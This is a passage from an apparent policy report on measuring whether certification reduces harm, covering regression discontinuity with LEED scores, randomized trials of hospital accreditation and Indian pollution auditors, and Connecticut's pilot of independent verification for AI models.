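Evaluators of ISO 14001 and the climate programs had to search for non-members that resembled members. If a certifier scores its applicants, those that narrowly fail are a ready-made comparison group. The US Green Building Council, a private body, scores buildings for its LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) label. Projects earn points for features such as efficient lighting, water-saving faucets and access to public transport. Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, studied 5,238 projects scored out of 69 points under rules for new construction. A project needed 26 points for basic certification, 33 for silver, 39 for gold and 52 for platinum.

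### Comparing buildings on either side of a cut-off

A building with 26 points may differ from one with 25 by a single water-saving feature, yet only the first gets a label. Regression discontinuity uses this jump to estimate what the label does:

effect at the cut-off = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it

Usually too few buildings score right at the cut-off to compare, so researchers fit one line through the buildings a few points below it and another through those a few points above. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

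Suppose energy use falls by 2 units for each extra point, because owners who care more about energy score higher, and the label itself, awarded at 26 points, cuts energy use by 6 units. Buildings that score 20–25 use 97 units on average, and those that score 26–31 use 79. The difference is 18 units, three times the label's true effect. But a line fitted to the buildings below the cut-off gives 90 units at 26 points, and a line fitted to those at or above it gives 84. The gap between the lines at the cut-off is 6 units, which matches the true effect.

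Unlike matching, regression discontinuity accounts for unrecorded traits, such as how much an owner cares about energy, as long as they change smoothly with the score. That assumption is reasonable if applicants can influence their scores but not control them exactly, so that borderline applicants land on either side of the cut-off by chance.

### Projects that cluster just above the cut-offs

LEED scores do not look like the result of luck.

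| Cut-off | Projects one point below | Projects at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Basic certification (26) | 1 | 243 |
| Silver (33) | 66 | 494 |
| Gold (39) | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum (52) | 1 | 65 |
| None (43, for comparison) | 258 | 192 |

Only one project in the data scored below 26, so researchers can't use these records to compare certified buildings with ones that failed. At best they can compare one level of the label with the next.

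Project teams have a lot of control over their scores. They choose which credits to pursue and submit documents for each one, and if the council denies a credit, they can send more evidence or appeal. According to Matisoff and colleagues, teams often aim slightly above a cut-off in case they lose a point.

Matisoff and colleagues estimated how many projects had raised their scores to reach a cut-off. They left out the scores around each cut-off, fitted a smooth curve to the number of projects at the remaining scores, and compared the curve with the actual counts near the cut-offs. They concluded that 15–20% of projects had scored higher than they would have without the marketing value of a better label. The cut-offs therefore seem to have made some buildings greener by LEED's measure, though a point for water or transport doesn't necessarily save energy.

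This clustering makes the comparison misleading. Suppose gold has no effect on energy use, and that 200 projects are heading for 38 points and 200 for 39. In each group, half the owners are keen and their buildings use 90 units of energy, while the other half are indifferent and their buildings use 110. If all the keen owners heading for 38 reach gold by finding one more point, perhaps for a shuttle bus, the buildings left at 38 average 110 units and those at 39 average 96.7. A researcher comparing the two groups would wrongly credit gold with saving 13.3 units.

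The real projects differed across the cut-offs. At silver, the share of projects with for-profit owners jumped by an estimated 12 percentage points, and the share with non-profit owners fell by 15. At gold, the share on college campuses rose by 11 points. The platinum estimates are unusable, since they imply that governments would have owned 163% of the buildings at the cut-off. Only seven projects scored 50 or 51, so the model had little data there. Matisoff and colleagues warn against attributing differences in energy efficiency to LEED levels, because the levels are closely tied to other traits of a project.

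### Testing for manipulated scores

A density test checks whether the number of applicants jumps at the cut-off. In the standard version, which the economist Justin McCrary proposed in 2008, the researcher estimates the distribution of scores separately on each side and tests whether the two curves meet at the cut-off. If they don't, some applicants have probably controlled which side they landed on.

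A simpler version of the test treats each applicant near the cut-off as equally likely to land on either side, like a coin toss. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) gives an example with 53 of 100 cases on one side, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 62% of the time. At LEED's gold cut-off, 523 of the 571 projects were on the upper side, which would almost never happen by chance.

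But the simple test can also raise false alarms. No label depends on scoring 43 instead of 42, yet the counts at those two scores split 258 to 192, and a fair coin would produce a split that uneven only about once in 500 tries. The counts differ because fewer buildings earn each higher score in that range. Matisoff and colleagues allowed for this kind of decline when they tested 43 as a fake cut-off, and found no significant jump.

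Whole-number scores are also a problem, because McCrary's test assumes a score that can take any value. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review of the method, lists a 2017 test by Frandsen for whole-number scores. To use it, the researcher must decide how smooth the distribution of scores would be without manipulation. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) offers another test, based on a known pattern in how often different digits occur.

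*Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) stresses that a smooth distribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid estimate. If an assessor lifted ten favored applicants over the pass mark and pushed ten others below it, the counts would look normal but the groups on either side would differ. Researchers therefore also check whether recorded traits jump at the pass mark, as ownership did at silver.

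Data can sometimes still be useful when scores have been manipulated. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) gives a method for calculating a range of possible effects, provided that researchers can work out what the scores would have looked like without manipulation. For LEED gold, the range would probably be too wide to be useful, because by one of Matisoff and colleagues' estimates, 376 of the 523 projects with 39 points would have scored differently without manipulation.

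### Two answers from metered energy use

Two evaluations of LEED compared the recorded energy use of labeled buildings with that of similar unlabeled ones, without using the cut-offs. *The effectiveness of US energy efficiency building labels* (Asensio and Delmas, 2017) used monthly electricity data for 178,777 commercial buildings in and around Los Angeles from 2005 to 2012. Of these, 254 took part in LEED, Energy Star or the Better Buildings Challenge. Energy Star is a federal label for buildings in the most efficient quarter of their type, and the Challenge offers energy audits but no label. The study matched the participating buildings with others on 12 traits, including size, age, location, rent and quality.

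Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021), in *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, studied 60 federal buildings, mostly offices and courthouses, that earned LEED certification after a retrofit. They matched each one with five other federal buildings of similar size and earlier energy use, then used difference-in-differences to compare changes in annual energy use per square foot from 1990 to 2019. They counted a building as a member from the date it registered for LEED, on average three years before certification, so the estimate includes the effect of improvements made to earn the label.

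| | Los Angeles | Federal buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Energy measured | Electricity | All energy used on site |
| Matched on earlier energy use | No | Yes |
| Estimated effect of LEED | 30% cut | 3% cut |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 12 points | 95% range from a 12% cut to a 6% rise |

The Los Angeles estimate for LEED just missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.06). The Energy Star estimate, a 19% cut, was significant. Statistical noise could explain part of the disagreement about LEED, because a true saving of about 10% would be compatible with both studies.

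Selection could explain more of the difference in energy use. A building must already be efficient to qualify for Energy Star, so it should use less energy than a similar unlabeled building even if the label changes nothing. Brolinson, Palmer and Walls (2020), in *Does Energy Star Certification Reduce Energy Use in Commercial Buildings?*, followed more than 4,400 US office buildings and found that rents rose 3.7% after certification while utility spending did not change. They concluded that Energy Star mainly identifies buildings that were already efficient. According to Asensio and Delmas, the same efficiency threshold applied to LEED.

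Asensio and Delmas checked for such bias in two ways. Before their retrofits, participating buildings did not differ significantly from their matches in electricity use. The same was true of 82 "prospect" buildings, which program managers had identified as promising but not yet contacted. The first check is reassuring, although a sizable difference can go undetected in a small sample. The second is weaker because the owners of those 82 buildings had not volunteered, so it can't show whether volunteers were more eager to save energy.

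The matches were also poorest for LEED, because its buildings averaged about 458,000 square feet and few unlabeled buildings were of that size and quality. Asensio and Delmas calculated how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to overturn each result, and got 1.53 for LEED. They interpret this as a 53% change in energy use, but in the method they used, the figure normally refers to the odds of joining. The result could therefore lose its significance if an unrecorded trait raised some owners' odds of joining by about half and also strongly affected energy use, as an owner's commitment easily could.

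The two studies also measured certification against different alternatives. From about 2010, federal policy pushed agencies to save energy in all their buildings, and energy use fell in buildings without LEED too, so a retrofit could have saved a lot of energy without saving more than the comparison buildings did. Private owners in Los Angeles were not under the same orders, so certification may have made more difference there. But Clay and colleagues report that Qiu and Kahn (2019), in *Impact of voluntary green certification on building energy performance*, used a method similar to Clay and colleagues' own and found no effect of LEED on commercial buildings in Phoenix.

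The federal effect may also be small because LEED rewards many things besides energy efficiency. Under the 2009 rules for existing buildings, energy accounted for 35 of 110 points, commuting options could earn 15, and hiring a LEED-accredited professional earned one. Clay and colleagues found that certified buildings with an energy score one standard deviation higher used about 12% less energy after registration, while those with higher water scores used more energy. The researchers suggest that owners with limited budgets spent money on water efficiency that they could have spent on energy efficiency.

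The federal study is the better evidence of certification's effect because it compares each building with its own past. But it includes only 60 certified buildings, too few to rule out a moderate saving.

### Pass marks that firms cannot aim for

Regression discontinuity has worked better in programs where applicants had less control over the result. *Process Standards and Management Practices* (Alfaro-Serrano, 2019) studies a Peruvian program that helped firms pay for certification to standards such as ISO 9001. Reviewers scored each firm's proposal, and only firms above a threshold received money. Because the scores of rejected firms were still on record, Alfaro-Serrano could survey firms on both sides of the threshold three years later.

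The subsidy raised the chance of certification by 65%. It also raised an index of management practices by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly through better monitoring and target-setting. The study did not measure harm. The effect on management practices may not come from certification alone, since funded firms also seemed more likely to improve their machinery and infrastructure.

The pass mark is even harder to aim for in Portugal's SME-Leader program, which gives small and medium-sized firms a certificate of financial health and access to guaranteed loans. The criteria change every year, and the government announces them only after firms have reported their accounts. Bonfim, Custódio and Raposo (2021), in *The sensitivity of SME's investment and employment to the cost of debt*, could work out from the accounts which firms were eligible, whether or not they applied.

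During the financial crisis, firms just above the mark increased their investment in fixed capital by 2.2 percentage points more than firms just below it. Only 36% of eligible firms took part, so the effect on those that did was about 2.2 ÷ 0.36 = 6.1 percentage points. This is the same division used in the instrumental-variable method, with eligibility as the instrument.

A safety certifier that wants to use its pass mark to study whether certification reduces harm needs to record every applicant's score, including failing scores, and measure harm the same way above and below the mark. It should record the score at the first assessment, because firms that expect to fail may withdraw before a final decision.

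The certifier should also hide the exact pass mark, or the weights given to different requirements, until it has scored the applicants. It can still publish the requirements so that firms know what to work on. LEED's visible cut-offs apparently encouraged owners to earn extra points, and hiding the mark may remove that incentive. A hidden mark could also make favoritism easier, so the certifier should give it to an outside party before scoring begins.

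Limits on resubmission matter for the same reason. If firms can retry until they pass, those left below the mark are the ones that gave up. An AI developer could likewise keep adjusting a model until it passed a known test. If a certifier allows retries, researchers can still compare firms by their first score. Suppose 95% of firms that narrowly passed at first eventually hold a certificate, compared with 45% of those that narrowly failed, and the first group has one fewer incident per firm each year. Dividing that one incident by 0.5, the difference in certification rates, gives two fewer incidents per certificate each year, assuming the first result affects harm only through certification.

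### Firms near the mark

Regression discontinuity estimates the effect only for firms near the pass mark. A firm that passes easily may have little left to improve, while one far below the mark might have to change a lot to qualify. The method also needs many borderline cases. A new AI certifier with 40 applicants might have only four or five close enough to the mark to compare.

The comparison can also miss much of certification's effect. Firms that score 25 and 26 have done almost the same work to prepare. If a program reduces harm mainly by getting firms to fix problems before the assessment, both groups will have improved, and the gap between them may be close to zero. The estimate includes only what the certificate adds after that work, for example through follow-up audits or firms' fear of losing it.

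## Two randomized trials: hospital accreditation and pollution auditors

Regression discontinuity relies on chance to determine which firms land just above or just below a pass mark, whereas in a randomized trial researchers assign firms by drawing lots. They can then compare firms that go through the whole certification process with firms that do none of it, and both groups can include firms far from the pass mark.

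Random assignment removes the selection effect because a firm's traits have no influence on which group it joins. Suppose researchers draw 50 firms at random from the invented industry of 40 careful and 60 careless ones, certify them, and leave the other 50 uncertified. Each group should contain about 20 careful and 30 careless firms, and without certification each would average 4.4 incidents a year. If the gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance, certification must have caused it. Unlike matching, random assignment balances even traits that nobody recorded. But it makes the groups equal only on average, and small groups can differ a lot.

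### Twenty South African hospitals

*The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) reports a randomized trial in KwaZulu-Natal, a South African province. In 1998 the province hired a private nonprofit, the Council for Health Services Accreditation of Southern Africa, to take its public hospitals through accreditation, the usual health care term for certifying a whole hospital. The trial used 20 of the province's 53 public acute-care hospitals, drawn at random within four size bands. Ten entered the program at once, and the other ten waited about two years.

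The accreditor's standards contained about 6,000 criteria in 28 areas, from resuscitation to laundry. Each hospital in the program received a written report on where it fell short, and facilitators helped its staff fix the problems before a final survey. The accreditor also scored the waiting hospitals twice, but gave them no reports or help.

Average compliance rose from 48% to 78% in the program hospitals and stayed at 43% in the waiting ones, an effect of 30 points with a 95% range of 23 to 37. On 424 criteria that the accreditor considered critical, compliance rose from 38% to 76% in the program hospitals and from 37% to 38% in the others. These figures exclude one very large program hospital, which postponed its final survey. Full accreditation required a score of at least 80% in every area, so only one hospital had earned it by the end of the study.

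A separate research team measured eight aspects of care at all 20 hospitals and found much smaller changes. In a reply published with the trial, Whittaker, Muller and Keegan, two of whom worked for the accreditor, matched each of the eight measures to the closest accreditation criteria. We can use their figures to compare the program's effect on the accreditation scores with its effect on the research team's measures, in each case subtracting the waiting hospitals' change from the program hospitals' change.

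| Aspect of care | Effect on the accreditor's related criteria (points) | Effect on the independent measure (points) | 95% range for the independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' perceptions of quality | +24 | +5.7 | +0.6 to +10.9 |
| Patient satisfaction | +28 | +1.5 | −2.8 to +5.7 |
| Explaining medicines to patients | +23 | +1.7 | −2.5 to +5.9 |
| Finding medical records | +23 | +3.1 | −6.1 to +12.2 |
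| Completeness of medical records | +7 | +5.7 | −1.4 to +12.9 |
| Completeness of surgical notes | +24 | −1.9 | −8.4 to +4.3 |
| Labeling of medicines on wards | +58 | +11.8 | −3.1 to +26.7 |
| Ward sanitation | +27 | −2.4 | Unclear |

The published range for sanitation, −5.7 to +12.0, doesn't fit an estimate of −2.4, and its signs are probably reversed. Only the effect on nurses' perceptions is statistically significant, and even that is weak evidence. Eight independent tests of a useless program would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. The nurses may also have known that their hospital was in the program.

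### Higher scores without much better care

One explanation is that the standards mostly required hospitals to have systems, such as training programs, infection-control procedures and risk monitoring. Salmon and colleagues think staff probably began with changes that didn't need doctors, such as writing job descriptions and posting procedures. A hospital could gain points for a policy on explaining medicines without any doctor spending longer with a patient. Across both groups, the share of patients who said doctors had fully explained their medicines fell from 63% to 57%.

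The compliance scores may also exaggerate how much the hospitals changed. The accreditor had an interest in the result, and it scored the two groups differently. For the first assessment, staff at the program hospitals scored their own hospitals and the accreditor checked the scores, while its surveyors assessed the waiting hospitals. At the end, outside surveyors under contract to the accreditor scored the program hospitals, and its regular surveyors scored the others. A 30-point effect is far too large to be chance, but part of it could come from the difference in scoring.

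Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey (2016), in *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, rated the evidence from this trial as "very low" certainty, even on compliance, because blinding was unclear, starting compliance and the timing of measurements differed, and the sample was small. Their search up to June 2015 found no other randomized trial that met their criteria.

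The independent measures may have missed some real improvement. Because of delays in funding and in developing the measures, the research team first visited the program hospitals about ten months after the accreditor's first survey, so the baseline included any progress made in those months. By then the program hospitals were already ahead on labeling (66% compared with 46%) and sanitation (60% compared with 50%).

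Random assignment lets researchers ignore a late baseline and compare the two groups' final scores. The program hospitals scored higher on all eight measures, including a 32-point lead on labeling. But the lottery had put five urban and two rural hospitals in the program group, and two urban and six rural ones in the waiting group, so some of the lead may have existed before the program. Researchers can't check this because nobody took the independent measurements before the program began.

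### Too small and too short to settle the question

Salmon and colleagues based their sample size on compliance. Seven hospitals that had already been through the program had gained about 26 points, and three hospitals per group would have been enough to detect a gain of that size. The researchers used ten per group to cover every size of hospital, but they did not calculate how many they would need for the measures of care.

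Judging from the published ranges, the trial had an 80% chance of finding a significant result only if the true effect was at least roughly 20 points for labeling, 10 for the completeness of medical records and 6 for patient satisfaction. Interviewing more people would have helped little, because the lottery assigned hospitals rather than nurses, and the 942 nurses in the second round worked in only 20 hospitals. Detecting effects half as large would take about four times as many hospitals. The need for so many participants would be a serious obstacle for any trial with only a few AI firms.

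The two rounds of independent measurement were also only about nine months apart, partly because the waiting hospitals wanted to start the program. Hospitals with longer gaps between visits did not show larger gains, but the gaps ranged only from six to twelve months.

Whittaker and colleagues also blame the fieldwork. Research assistants sometimes worked 16-hour days, and some patients described visibly dirty wards as clean. Others said they knew how to take their medicine but could not explain it once an assistant took the packet away. These errors probably occurred in both groups, so they are more likely to have hidden a benefit than to have created one.

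The researchers had also planned to count newborn deaths and surgical wound infections, the outcomes closest to harm, but hospitals documented deaths too inconsistently and only nine regularly performed surgery. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether accreditation prevented injuries or deaths.

### A larger trial in Tanzania

King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, avoided several of these problems. They studied SafeCare, which certifies clinics and hospitals at five levels, in 237 private and church-run facilities in Tanzania that had agreed to take part. A lottery determined which 118 facilities received an assessment, an improvement plan, mentoring, training and access to loans, and which 119 received only the assessment.

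About two years later, healthy fieldworkers posed as patients with symptoms of asthma, tuberculosis and other illnesses, and recorded how staff treated them. Staff had agreed to such visits but did not know when they would happen. Other fieldworkers, who did not know which facilities were in the program, observed whether staff took the right steps to prevent infection.

| | Full program | Assessment only | Estimated effect in points (95% range) |
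|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SafeCare's standards | 55.2% | 50.8% | +4.4 (+0.9 to +7.7) |
| Correct steps to prevent infection | 56.9% | 54.7% | +2.2 (−0.2 to +4.7) |
| Correct treatment of undercover patients | 27.0% | 29.2% | −2.8 (−8.6 to +3.1) |

The program probably didn't produce a big improvement in either measure of care, because the trial was large enough that it would likely have detected one. But the program raised compliance with its own standards by only 4.4 points, so the trial can't show what a 30-point rise would have done. Facilities received an average of 3.1 mentoring visits instead of the planned five. Scores rose 8.7 points even at facilities that received only the assessment, perhaps because the government was inspecting facilities at the time and threatening to close bad ones.

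The Tanzanian data also show the selection problem. When King and colleagues pooled all the facilities, those with higher SafeCare levels were more likely to treat the undercover patients correctly. Without the lottery, a researcher could easily have credited the program with that difference. The randomized comparison found no such benefit, so the more likely explanation is that better-run facilities both scored higher and treated patients better.

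### Changing who pays the pollution auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must by law submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor, who therefore has a reason to keep the client happy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, a lottery put 233 under new rules:

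- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

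The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors, typically for about 24,000 rupees. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Independent re-measurement at a sample of these plants confirmed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, exceeded the legal limit, but 59% of the independent readings did. Across all pollutants, auditors understated the share of readings above the limit by 29 percentage points. The new rules reduced this false reporting by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from more honest auditors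 signing up.

About six months after the last audits, technical agencies measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. To isolate the effect of the audit reform, Duflo and colleagues left out plants that were also in a separate experiment with extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers had good reason to treat the extreme readings as genuine, since those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

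The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The plants that cut pollution were mainly the dirtiest, and many remained over the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. Closure warnings and utility disconnections made up less than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit by up to 50%, but more than 70% of its actions against plants with a reading over ten times the limit.

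Compliance was a poor guide to harm in both trials. The hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal met many more standards, but measured care changed little. In Gujarat, plants polluted less even though the number meeting the standard changed little, so an evaluation that counted only passes and failures would have missed the benefit.

The auditors' own reports would have been even more misleading. They showed pollution 0.10 standard deviations higher at plants under the new rules, because auditors there hid less of it. Independent measurement in both groups kept this detection effect out of the final comparison.

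### What the Gujarat trial leaves open

The trial shows that the way auditing is organized can affect both auditors' honesty and plants' pollution. It can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the same plants received all of them. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, since the pollution auditors reported at these plants jumped when it began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, although the cost omits some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

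The pollution auditor trial does not show whether joining a certification program reduces harm. The law required audits in both groups, so the trial did not compare audited plants with unaudited ones. Plants could not escape an honest auditor by leaving the program, as they could if certification were voluntary. The reports also went to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas a private certifier can usually only withdraw its certificate.

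The findings are still relevant to voluntary programs because firms that seek ISO 14001 certificates also choose and pay their auditors. The same conflict of interest might help explain why outside certification had no discernible effect on emissions in Responsible Care.

### Offering firms a reason to join

The province of KwaZulu-Natal could assign hospitals to accreditation because it ran them, but no one can order a private firm into a voluntary program. If more firms apply than a certifier can assess at once, it can draw lots to decide which go first, but the comparison ends when the second group starts. If there is no queue, researchers can use an encouragement design, in which they offer randomly chosen firms a reason to join, such as paying their certification fee, and let each firm decide.

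The researchers should not then compare the firms that joined with those that didn't, because that would bring back the selection effect. They should compare all the firms that received the offer with all those that did not. The offer divides firms into three kinds:

- a share *a* would join with or without it, and average A incidents
- a share *n* would stay out either way, and average N incidents
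- a share *c* would join only with the offer, and average Y(1) incidents as members and Y(0) as non-members

Because the offers are random, these shares should be about the same in both groups. Average harm is therefore:

offered firms: H₁ = aA + nN + cY(1)

unoffered firms: H₀ = aA + nN + cY(0)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves H₁ − H₀ = c × [Y(1) − Y(0)]. Nobody can tell exactly which firms the offer moved, but the share *c* is easy to calculate. The proportion that joins is J₁ = a + c among offered firms and J₀ = a among unoffered ones, so J₁ − J₀ = c. Dividing gives:

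effect on firms moved by the offer = (H₁ − H₀) ÷ (J₁ − J₀)

Suppose researchers offer to pay the certification fee for 100 firms, chosen at random from 200. Fifty of these firms join, compared with 20 of the other 100, and certification prevents one incident a year at each firm that joins only because of the offer.

| Kind of firm | Firms in each group | Incidents per firm, offered group | Incidents per firm, unoffered group |
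|---|---|---|---|
| Joins either way | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Stays out either way | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Joins only with the offer | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| All firms | 100 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The groups differ by 0.3 incidents per firm and by 30 percentage points in joining, so the estimated effect of joining is −0.3 ÷ 0.3 = −1 incident per firm, which matches the true effect. Comparing all 70 members with all 130 non-members would give −2.3, more than twice as large.

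This is the instrumental-variable method with a random offer as the instrument. The lottery makes the offer unrelated to how safe a firm already is, but the offer could still affect harm in ways other than through joining. The letter alone might make firms more careful, as Ohio's invitations to Tox-Minus may have done. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending both groups the same safety information and offering to pay the fee for only one group.

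The formula also assumes that the offer doesn't deter any firm that would otherwise have joined, which is usually plausible when the offer is to pay the firm's fee. As with difference-in-differences, one firm's membership must not change the harm another firm causes. Someone also has to measure harm the same way in both groups, as the technical agencies did in Gujarat.

As with other instruments, the result applies only to firms that joined because of the offer, which might be small ones that couldn't otherwise afford certification. A government deciding whether to subsidize certification may care more about the difference before division, −0.3 incidents per offered firm. That figure measures the effect of the offer, and it holds even if the offer also changed incidents in ways other than through membership.

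The main practical problem is that an offer may persuade too few firms to join. Dividing by 0.3 also multiplies the margin of error by more than three. To estimate the effect as precisely as a trial in which every assigned firm joined and no other firm did, researchers would need about 1 ÷ 0.3², or 11, times as many firms. If the offer persuaded only 10% of firms to join, they would need 100 times as many.

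Some offers have little or no effect on take-up. In Tanzania, SafeCare's staff helped facilities in the program apply for loans to pay for improvements, but only two of the 118 took one, as did two of the 119 in the comparison group. Using that offer to estimate the effect of a loan would require dividing by the difference in take-up between the two groups, which was almost zero. Researchers should try an offer on a few firms before building a trial around it.

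## Connecticut's pilot of independent AI verification

Connecticut could still build a lottery or random offers into its AI verification pilot, because it doesn't open until October 1, 2027. The state will approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AI companies can then choose whether to have one check their models.

Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), Public Act 26-15, scheduled the pilot for July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030. Lawmakers repealed that section the same year and put a similar one into the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026), Public Act 26-100. The pilot will now run for three and a half years and end on March 31, 2031.

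### What the act requires

IVOs will assess whether AI models follow best practices for preventing personal injury, property damage, data privacy harms and other harms. An organization that wants to become an IVO must say which risks it will cover. For each one it must propose:

- a definition of the acceptable level of risk
- metrics that can show whether that level produces good outcomes
- a target for each metric, with data sources and methods of measurement
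- a way to check that verified models keep meeting the metrics

For example, an IVO for medical chatbots might propose a target of no more than five harmful dosing errors per million conversations, with doctors reviewing a random sample each month. IVOs must also have procedures for reassessing a verified model after a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment context, and for suspending its verification if necessary.

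Each IVO must share data with the state's Department of Consumer Protection, which runs the pilot, and send it an annual report. An analysis that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) published with the bill names the attorney general as the recipient, but the final text names the department.

Companies that join can expect some publicity. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that they will be able to earn seals of approval, though the act doesn't create a common seal. They also get a legal benefit if someone sues over an injury or property damage caused by a verified model. The court may hear evidence of the verification, as long as the case concerns a risk the IVO had approval to cover. A company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The evidence is never a defense when the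 attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, in consultation with the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy. The institute chooses the criteria and methods, and reports the results to lawmakers by January 31, 2029. It may consider whether the pilot met its targets for reducing harm, how many companies took part and how the pilot affected innovation.

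The act doesn't require a comparison group for the AI verification pilot. But it does require evaluators of a separate fire-inspection pilot to compare participating towns with their own records from before that pilot began and, where practicable, with similar towns that did not take part.

The AI evaluation must also survey similar laws in other states. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directed a legislative commission to study an IVO framework and, if it recommended one, the feasibility of licensing verifiers, with a report due by November 1, 2026. A bill before the Assembly that year would have required IVOs to hold a state license.

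### The case for private verifiers, and the case against

The pilot draws on what the scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and AI developers must pay one of them for oversight. Connecticut's version is voluntary, unlike Illinois's mandatory audits.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), argues that governments lack the speed and expertise to regulate AI alone, and that companies can't be trusted to grade themselves. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that the government set safety standards and that licensed verifiers compete to check whether companies meet them. Companies would opt in to gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom's report on a February 2026 workshop, predicts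 that competition will lead to better tests. Typical tests use a handful of prompts, but some failures emerge only after hundreds of exchanges with a user.

In a longer version of its first article, Fathom says that verifiers should use their own tools to examine a company's models instead of auditing its paperwork. This would avoid one weakness of ISO 14001 and the South African hospital program, both of which gave organizations credit for having systems and procedures whether or not results improved.

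Critics doubt that verifiers will be strict with the companies that hire them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls the arrangement a conflict of interest. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the AI companies they evaluate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

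In the Gujarat trial, auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid badly understated pollution, which supports the critics' worry about who pays. Competition could make this worse if companies look for the most lenient verifier. Connecticut's IVOs might also compete by proposing easier targets. Under the act, each IVO proposes its own acceptable levels of risk and the department decides whether to approve the IVO, although Fathom described the standards in the pilot as "set by the state".

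The same trial suggests a remedy that the pilot could test. An IVO must have a policy on conflicts of interest, but the act doesn't say who picks each company's IVO. The department could ask IVOs that cover the same risks to accept some randomly assigned companies, while other companies choose their own IVO. Outside experts would recheck a sample of the verified models without knowing how each company got its IVO. If they found more failures among models whose developers had chosen their IVO, that would be good evidence for the critics' objection.

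AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money. Insurers would then have a strong reason to judge accurately the risk of harms that lead to claims, but much less reason to worry about a privacy violation that the victim never discovers.

### What the pilot could reveal as written

Even without a comparison group, reports from the pilot's IVOs could show how many companies want verification, whether verifiers can measure the risks they promise to cover, and how often a model fails or loses its status after an update. If five IVOs can't agree on how to count a privacy violation, lawmakers should know that before making the program permanent.

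The reports could also show whether verified models met their targets, but that would be weak evidence that verification reduced harm. Suppose medical chatbots make eight harmful dosing errors per million conversations when the pilot opens, and a year later the verified ones make four, which meets the IVO's target of five. If better models have also reduced errors to four at companies that never joined, verification hasn't prevented any errors. AI models are improving so quickly that a comparison with the previous year would be especially misleading.

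The act also gives IVOs a reason to search less thoroughly for harm. The department may revoke an IVO's approval if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm its program was meant to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This penalty is sensible, but the IVO supplies much of the data that would expose the flaw, so someone else needs to check the results, as in Gujarat.

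Members also will not be typical AI companies. The legal benefit applies only to suits over injury and property damage, so it should appeal most to companies that expect such suits, perhaps because their products are used for riskier purposes. But a company with a careful safety team would pass verification more easily, so members could start out either riskier or safer than other companies.

### Fewer lawsuits without fewer injuries

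The pilot changes people's reasons to sue, so lawsuits may be a misleading measure of its effect on harm. Their advantage is that court records are public and cover companies inside and outside the pilot.

Suppose verified companies' AI models injure 100 people, similar unverified companies' models injure another 100, and 20 people in each group would normally sue. Juries can hear that a state-approved body verified the first set of models, which makes those cases harder to win. Lawyers turn down some of the weaker ones because they are paid only if they win, so only 12 people sue the verified companies. Those companies face 40% fewer lawsuits, although verification prevented no injuries.

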